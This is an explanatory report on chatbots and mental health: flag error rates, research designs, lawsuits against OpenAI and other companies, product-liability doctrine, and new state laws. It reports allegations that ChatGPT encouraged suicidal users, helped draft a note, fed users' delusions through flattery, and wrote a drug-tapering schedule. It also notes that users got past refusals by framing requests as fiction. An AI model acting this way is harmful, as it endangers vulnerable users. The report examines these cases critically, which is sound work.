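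OpenAI warns that false alarms can outnumber real cases when a condition is rare. Suppose that 0.07% of users are psychotic or manic, and that software designed to detect them flags 90% of ill users and wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy ones. Among a million users, it would flag 630 of the 700 ill ones and about 999 healthy ones, so only about 39% of its flags would be right. Among 800 million users, it would flag about 800,000 healthy people and miss 56,000 ill ones.

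Small changes in specificity make a large difference:

| Specificity | Ill people flagged per million users | Healthy people flagged per million users | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86% |

The hypothetical detector would flag 0.16% of users, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, and would flag 0.1% even if nobody were ill. OpenAI must therefore have used a more specific detector or corrected its count for errors, so it doesn't follow that 61% of its 560,000 are false alarms. The company did not publish its detector's error rates alongside the estimates, so outsiders can't tell how far off the estimates might be.

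In the log study, a language model flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, and people confirmed 82 of them (62%). They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages it flagged for suicidal thoughts (85%). The logs came from people in serious trouble. A detector's flags would probably be wrong more often among ordinary users, for whom such thoughts are much rarer.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the company responds to them. If ChatGPT responds to a flag by asking how the user has been sleeping, 800,000 unnecessary questions do little harm compared with the benefit of reaching 504,000 people who are ill. The same error rate would be disastrous if the company called the police instead.

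### What could settle the question

A randomized trial of whether chatbots cause psychosis would be hard to run because first episodes are rare, at perhaps 25 per 100,000 people a year. Even if chatbots doubled the risk, a one-year trial that assigned people to use a chatbot or avoid one would need about 190,000 participants to detect the effect reliably. With that many, there would be about 24 expected cases among those avoiding chatbots and 48 among those using them. It would also be hard to find enough people willing to give up chatbots for a year.

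A more practical study would follow people whom doctors already consider at high risk of psychosis, for example because they have mild or brief psychotic symptoms. Roughly a fifth of them develop psychosis within a few years. Researchers could ask those who use chatbots to share their logs, and could assess their symptoms and sleep every month. If symptoms usually worsened before chatbot use increased, heavy use would look like a sign of illness. If use increased first, and symptoms worsened most in people whose chatbots agreed with them, that would support the trigger and amplifier explanations. Sarma's group at UCSF has begun a related study that compares patients' chat logs with what doctors know about their mental health.

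A trial could test whether heavy chatbot use contributes to psychosis by randomly assigning high-risk patients who already use chatbots to usual care, either alone or with help limiting their use, especially at night. About 600 people would be enough to detect a difference if 30% of one group and 20% of the other developed psychosis. If fewer people became ill in the group helped to cut down, this would be strong evidence that heavy use contributes to psychosis in vulnerable people, though it would not show the same for anyone else. A second trial could change how readily the chatbot agrees with people but not how long they use it, to test whether the problem is the conversation or the lost sleep. Østergaard has called for controlled experiments on how a chatbot's behaviour affects patients' symptoms.

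Researchers would need much larger samples to study people with no known vulnerability. Companies could let independent researchers link chat logs to health records, with users' consent. The researchers could then compare psychiatric admissions, as well as signs of delusion in conversations, before and after an update like the one in April 2025. Au Yeung and colleagues also propose a reporting system like the ones for side effects of medicines. Such a system can detect an unusual pattern early, but it can't show how often harm occurs, because nobody reports the conversations that did no harm.

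The two studies from late 2026 do not settle whether chatbots cause psychosis, since Bergson and colleagues relied on doctors' notes and Morrin and colleagues on people who had come forward to report harm. But doctors can give useful advice without knowing the answer. Someone who is sleeping three hours a night because of a chatbot should stop using it at night, even if the illness came first.

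## What the lawsuits allege and what the law now requires

Courts may have to decide these lawsuits before scientists find out whether chatbots cause psychiatric crises, which could take years. An American civil jury decides only whether a claim is more likely true than not. It also considers one person rather than users in general, so a family could win or lose regardless of whether chatbots help most people or harm many.

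By 1 December 2026, 33 lawsuits against OpenAI were part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Several states had also sued the company. Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from the complaints, whose allegations no court has tested.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco, citing his ChatGPT logs as evidence. Their complaint says he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about suicidal thoughts by November. At first it encouraged him to think positively. It repeatedly told him to seek help, but the complaint alleges that from January GPT-4o also gave him information about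 methods, discouraged him from letting his family see what he was planning, and helped him draft a note.

The parents mainly blame OpenAI's decisions. Fortune (2025) reports that they allege OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because OpenAI put engagement first. They also say that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They later added that OpenAI had removed such a safeguard before launching GPT-4o. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists their claims as defective design and failure to warn (under both strict liability and negligence), wrongful death, and violation of California's Unfair Competition Law.

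The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering can't have contributed to Adam's death, because OpenAI released it two weeks afterward. His parents have to show that the earlier version was defective.

In November 2025, OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility for it. It said that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, had looked for information from another AI service and a website, and had told ChatGPT that people close to him ignored his cries for help. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times, and that he got around its warnings by pretending to write about a character. It argued that he had broken its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

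Much of OpenAI's account can be true along with much of what the parents say. The hundred referrals are the strongest fact in OpenAI's favour, but they also suggest that the product detected the danger a hundred times and continued the conversation. The trick with the character helps OpenAI less than it may seem to, because testers posing as teenagers got past refusals in much the same way, which suggests that the company could have expected it.

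OpenAI also asked the family for footage of Adam's memorial services, a list of attendees, and the names of everyone who had supervised him in the previous five years. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the requests "despicable". A company accused of causing a death is entitled to look for other causes, but requests like these may deter other families from suing.

The case has not moved far since. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped it with 11 others to be handled together and paused all 12 until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported the move. The Raines opposed it, perhaps because theirs was the oldest case and they had the most to lose from waiting. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that on 4 August the new judge, Ethan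 Schulman, appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs. None of these steps decides whether OpenAI is liable.

### The other private lawsuits

Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven suits against OpenAI on 6 November 2025. They claimed that the company had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that the model was sycophantic and manipulative, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Four of the suits concern people who died by suicide: Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking (26) and Joseph Ceccanti (48).

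Shamblin told ChatGPT at about four in the morning that it was time to end his life. The chatbot answered with a farewell that praised him, as quoted in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Enneking's family says ChatGPT told him that only imminent, specific plans would be reported to the authorities. They allege that he later described such a plan and that nobody reported it.

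The other three plaintiffs are alive. Jacob Irwin came to believe in a theory that would let people travel faster than light and spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities, according to Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025). Allan Brooks, a Canadian entrepreneur, used ChatGPT for emails and other work for nearly two years before the product changed "without warning", according to Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in his case. Shi and colleagues describe a similar path from office work to emotional reliance, but they attribute it to habit, while Brooks blames a change in the product.

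Later suits allege other kinds of harm. In December 2025, a woman's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft after her son killed her and then himself. Fortune (2025) describes it as the first such suit to link a chatbot to a homicide. Paul Hebert, who has written a book about dependency, sued in May 2026 and alleges that OpenAI ignored four notifications about suicide, according to Tech Observer. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports another plaintiff's claim that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he already had. Google faces a similar case from the father of Jonathan Gavalas, who died in October 2025. The father alleges that Gemini convinced his son that he was on a secret mission to free a sentient AI wife.

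One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide on 22 April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026) says that he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. According to the suit, he asked the chatbot in late March whether he should kill himself, and it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. The case may be among the hardest to prove because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT by late March, so evidence about that model's rushed launch won't be enough. If the allegations are right, they would also suggest that replacing GPT-4o did not solve the problem.

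### The epilepsy case

In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old Chinese woman living in Seattle, sued OpenAI over her death from a seizure that February. They allege that she felt her epilepsy medication was slowing her thinking and asked ChatGPT about taking less, and that it encouraged her and designed a schedule that reduced her dose to zero over several weeks. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their argument that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested whether the schedule contributed to her death.

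The case doesn't raise the most difficult question in the suicide suits, because Wan was not trying to die. The medical link is also simpler than the one between flattery and psychosis, because stopping an anti-seizure drug is well known to bring on seizures. Her parents would still have to show that she followed the schedule and that she would not have stopped taking the drug anyway, since people with epilepsy sometimes stop without asking anyone.

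A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed getting care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

### What the states allege

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The state attorney general's office called the case the first of its kind by a state (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). According to PPC Land (2026), the complaint has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation.

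Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that each state filed in its own courts, but that the eight share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. The complaints therefore don't represent eight independent investigations. The states' main allegation is that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. They cite suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice, as well as poor tax advice and AI agents that commit computer crimes. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

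To win on deception, a state generally has to show that a company's claims were likely to mislead consumers, which is easier than showing, as the families must, that a chatbot caused a particular death. But "safe" is a vague word, and OpenAI can point to its own public warnings, such as its August 2025 admission about long conversations.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Under strict liability, a company that sells a defective product can be liable for injuries even if it was careful. The rule is for products, so someone harmed by a service, such as bad advice from an accountant, normally has to prove negligence, meaning that the provider failed to take reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, according to Focal News. If the court disagrees, the families can use the large body of established law on defects and warnings, which George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot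 Liability* (2026) says some would call "highly punitive". If the court agrees with OpenAI, the families lose their strict liability claims but keep their negligence claims.

The best-known ruling on this question came in a lawsuit against Character.AI by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and treated the app as a product (*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, 2025), but only for claims about the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. The ruling doesn't bind California courts, and no jury or appeals court tested it because the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026.

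ChatGPT's memory and its lack of an automatic cut-off are clearly design, while a particular sentence about Stoic philosophy looks more like an idea. Sycophancy is harder to classify because training produces it, but it exists only in what the chatbot writes. This probably explains why the petition that led to the San Francisco Superior Court's order attributes the harm to memory, humanlike mannerisms, flattery and constant availability, and contains less about individual replies.

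Companies can also argue that a chatbot's output is speech, which the US Constitution protects. The judge in Garcia's case said she was not prepared to accept this at that stage. The argument has come up again in a suit by a woman whose husband was killed in a mass shooting at Florida State University. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the shooting, and she told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI also says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

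### Whether the design was defective

California has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, as the Raines argue, among other things, in their case. It fails the second if the design's risks outweigh its benefits, considering whether a safer design was practical. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design helped cause the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

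The first test is hard to apply to a product this new, because an ordinary consumer in 2024 may have had no clear idea how ChatGPT would respond to someone who was suicidal. The second test involves comparing the chatbot with a better-designed one, much as critics of the industry do. OpenAI's later improvements help the families here, since they suggest that a safer chatbot was possible. But American courts often limit the use of later improvements as proof of an earlier fault, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. OpenAI could also say that it didn't yet know how to build the safer version.

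The benefits also count, and much could depend on whether the judge tells the jury to consider everything ChatGPT does for hundreds of millions of people or only the decision not to end conversations about suicide. Almost any design will look worthwhile if the jury considers everything. The benefit of that one decision is much smaller, although a user who finds the conversation closed may feel abandoned.

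### Whether suicide breaks the chain of causation

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free choice that broke the causal link between an earlier wrong and the death. California courts have made exceptions, allowing claims against a wrongdoer whose conduct left a person unable to resist a suicidal impulse, and against hospitals that had taken charge of a suicidal patient. Otherwise, the defendant's conduct must be a "substantial factor" in the harm but need not be its only cause. Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts therefore don't by themselves rule out OpenAI's liability.

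An older case, *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), may help OpenAI more. The parents of a young man who had died by suicide sued the church whose pastors had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. OpenAI could argue that it owes its users no greater duty than a pastor does. The families can answer that they allege ChatGPT helped and encouraged people to die, not merely that it failed to refer them to a professional.

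The lawsuits also rely on criminal law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that four of the first eight suits cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and one cites manslaughter. These are civil cases, but the families argue that breaking a law meant to protect people counts as negligence. It is difficult to prove that the aid or encouragement was deliberate, because a language model has no intent that a court would recognise. The families have to show intent in the people who designed and released the product, who had never heard of the users who died.

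Since January 2026, a California statute (AB 316) has barred OpenAI and other developers from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation and argue that others share the fault.

### What a warning in the terms of use is worth

Terms of use are a weak defence against a claim for injury or death, though they can settle some other disputes between a company and a customer. California courts generally don't let the maker of a consumer product escape strict liability through a contract. People under 18 can cancel most contracts, and relatives who sue for their own loss may never have agreed to the terms.

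OpenAI's argument that Adam misused the product has a similar weakness, because a maker has to plan for misuse it can foresee, such as people standing on the top step of a ladder. OpenAI could hardly call such use unforeseeable after publishing its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, but that estimate came six months after Adam's death.

A warning also has to describe the danger. A user who reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes" would know to check a date, but would not learn that the chatbot may agree with him more and more as he gets ill. Someone who is already delusional may be unable to act on any warning. Warnings work better for parents, who could keep a child off the product, and for people asking about medicines or diet.

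### What chat logs can prove

Few earlier cases about suicide had evidence this detailed. A chat log can show what the chatbot wrote and when, whether it offered a crisis line, and whether the user had mentioned an earlier attempt. OpenAI's internal records can show whether its software flagged the messages and what the company did next. Together, these records are strong evidence of how the chatbot behaved and what OpenAI could have known.

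Chat logs are imperfect evidence about users, because people lie to chatbots, delete conversations and confide in others offline. Complaints may also leave out replies that help the company. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports, for example, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of Mathias Habib's sessions. The count doesn't show who used the words first. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT raised dark ideas unprompted, but also that the conversation changed after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, so the full log will matter more than the count.

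Experts could also feed a dead user's messages into a safer version of the model. This would help to prove a design defect by showing that better replies were possible, but it can't show that the person would have lived. After the first different reply, the user might have written something else, called a friend, or opened another chatbot, so the rest of the logged messages would no longer apply.

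### What the law requires of chatbots

Most of the new American rules come from the states. The table covers four of them as the legislatures passed them.

| Law | In force since | Main requirement | Whether it covers ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may offer therapy, and AI may not conduct it | Probably not, if the company doesn't present it as therapy |
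| New York, General Business Law article 47 | November 2025 | Companion chatbots must refer suicidal users to crisis services and remind everyone that they are not human | Unclear |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Companion chatbots must have a published procedure for suicidal content, with extra protection for minors | Probably |
| California, AB 489 | January 2026 | AI may not imply that a licensed clinician is giving the advice | Yes |

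The Illinois act defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental health, and sets fines of up to $10,000. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork, but may not let it talk to clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions. The act exempts peer support, religious counselling, and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. A company that calls its product an assistant for any task has a good argument that the act doesn't apply, even if many people use the product as a therapist. Slingshot AI stopped offering Ash, its mental health chatbot, in Illinois, so the act may have removed a chatbot built for mental health while leaving the general-purpose ones in place.

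Nevada and Utah passed laws in 2025 that also depend largely on how a company presents its chatbot. Nevada forbids AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide mental health care, and Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

New York law defines a companion as a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. ChatGPT can do all three, but the law applies to systems designed to simulate a relationship and exempts those that a company mainly designs and markets for efficiency, research or technical help. A chatbot covered by the law must tell users that it isn't human at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. If it doesn't, the state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Experience with ELIZA suggests that such reminders won't help much.

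California's definition is wider. It covers any AI system that gives humanlike responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, but ChatGPT has many other uses. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must suggest a break every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one. The law took effect after the deaths in the first wave of lawsuits, so those families have to rely on older law.

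None of the four requires a company to show that its chatbot is safe before releasing it, or to publish how often its replies go wrong.

### Federal agencies and other countries

In November 2025 the FDA's advisers met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The meeting concerned products marketed as treatments for patients, which excludes ChatGPT even if people use it that way.

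The Federal Trade Commission has a wider reach, because it can act against any company that deceives consumers. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for effects on children. The commission defined companion chatbots by what they do, so its inquiry included general-purpose products. Such an order gathers information and doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

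The European Union has largely answered the question that the San Francisco court is considering. Its new Product Liability Directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product and allows compensation for medically recognised psychological harm. If the technology makes a defect or its effect too difficult to prove, a court can presume it, and the company must then disprove it. The directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. However, it excludes information from the definition of a product, and companies will probably argue that a chatbot's reply is information.

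In Australia, industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require chatbot services to keep minors away from sexual conversations and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Whether the codes apply depends on what a service can generate, so they can cover general-purpose chatbots.

### Age checks, parental controls and alerts

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or turn off memory and voice. If the system detects signs of acute distress, a small team reviews the case and may alert the parent. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their behaviour and account details. It gives more restricted answers to users it estimates are under 18, and adults wrongly classed as minors can verify their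 age, for example with a selfie. Anthropic requires Claude's users to be adults, and Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors in November 2025.

The states consider OpenAI's safeguards inadequate. The first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) consists of the words "Not so", with a footnote to OpenAI's page on parental controls. Bernard and Hendrix report that the later complaints object to the company's 12+ and 13+ age ratings and call some safeguards easy to get round.

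Linked accounts also depend on cooperation. A teenager can refuse the link or open a second account, and the parents most likely to set one up may be those who already know what their child is doing. Age-estimation software covers more people but makes mistakes. In a hypothetical case where 100,000 of a million users are under 18, software that identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults would restrict 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, and miss 10,000 minors. A third of the people restricted would be adults, who would then have to prove their age or accept the limits.

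### The case for and against restriction

The case for restricting minors' use is fairly strong. Many are too young to judge the advice, they can't legally agree to the risks, and some of the worst allegations concern them. Restriction also puts the burden on companies, which know far more about their products than any parent can. The clinicians would also limit what chatbots do for adults with severe illness, but identifying those adults would require the kind of monitoring that many of them fear.

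Restricting chatbots would also take help away from people who have little else. Most of the young users in RAND's survey had told nobody they asked a chatbot for advice. If the chatbot refused, some of them might talk to a parent, but others might talk to no one. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill on minors (AB 1064) in October 2025, saying it was so broad that it might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether.

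Alerts have the same problem. A warning to a parent could save a child's life, but it could also reveal to a violent father that his daughter has been talking about him. Adults also have reasons for secrecy, such as fear of being admitted to hospital. Once users know that a conversation can lead to a phone call, those with the most to hide will probably say less, giving the chatbot fewer chances to respond well.

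Every check also creates records, and age verification may require users to give an image of their face or an identity document to the company that holds their most private conversations. In a proposed class action, two users accuse OpenAI of letting outside contractors review millions of chats without consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). But a company that never looks at conversations can't notice when someone is in danger, and the Raines say OpenAI should have acted on that kind of danger.

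Companies can take measures that burden users much less than age checks or calls to parents, such as making chatbots less sycophantic, stopping them from writing medication schedules without a doctor's involvement, and publishing their error rates. The new state laws mostly require disclosures, referrals and reminders instead, perhaps because a regulator can more easily check whether a reminder appeared than whether a reply was too agreeable. The lawsuits could influence design more, since a large verdict would give every company a reason to change its chatbot. But it could also give companies a reason to end any conversation that turns to suicide, including those that are keeping someone safe.
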